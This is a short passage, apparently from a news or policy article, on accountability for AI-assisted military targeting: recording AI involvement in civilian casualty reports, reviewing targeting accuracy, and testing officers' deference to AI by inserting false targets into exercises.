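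Someone has to read these records, however. At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, which the law doesn't specifically require. Feldstein wanted reviews after operations to measure how often AI-assisted systems had identified targets correctly. But according to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general found in May that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and had stopped funding a platform for the data.

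Commanders could measure how much their officers defer to an AI system before any real strike by putting false targets into an exercise and counting how many the officers reject. One false target might be a site labeled as a barracks whose latest photograph shows a playground. Airport security agencies test their screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags.
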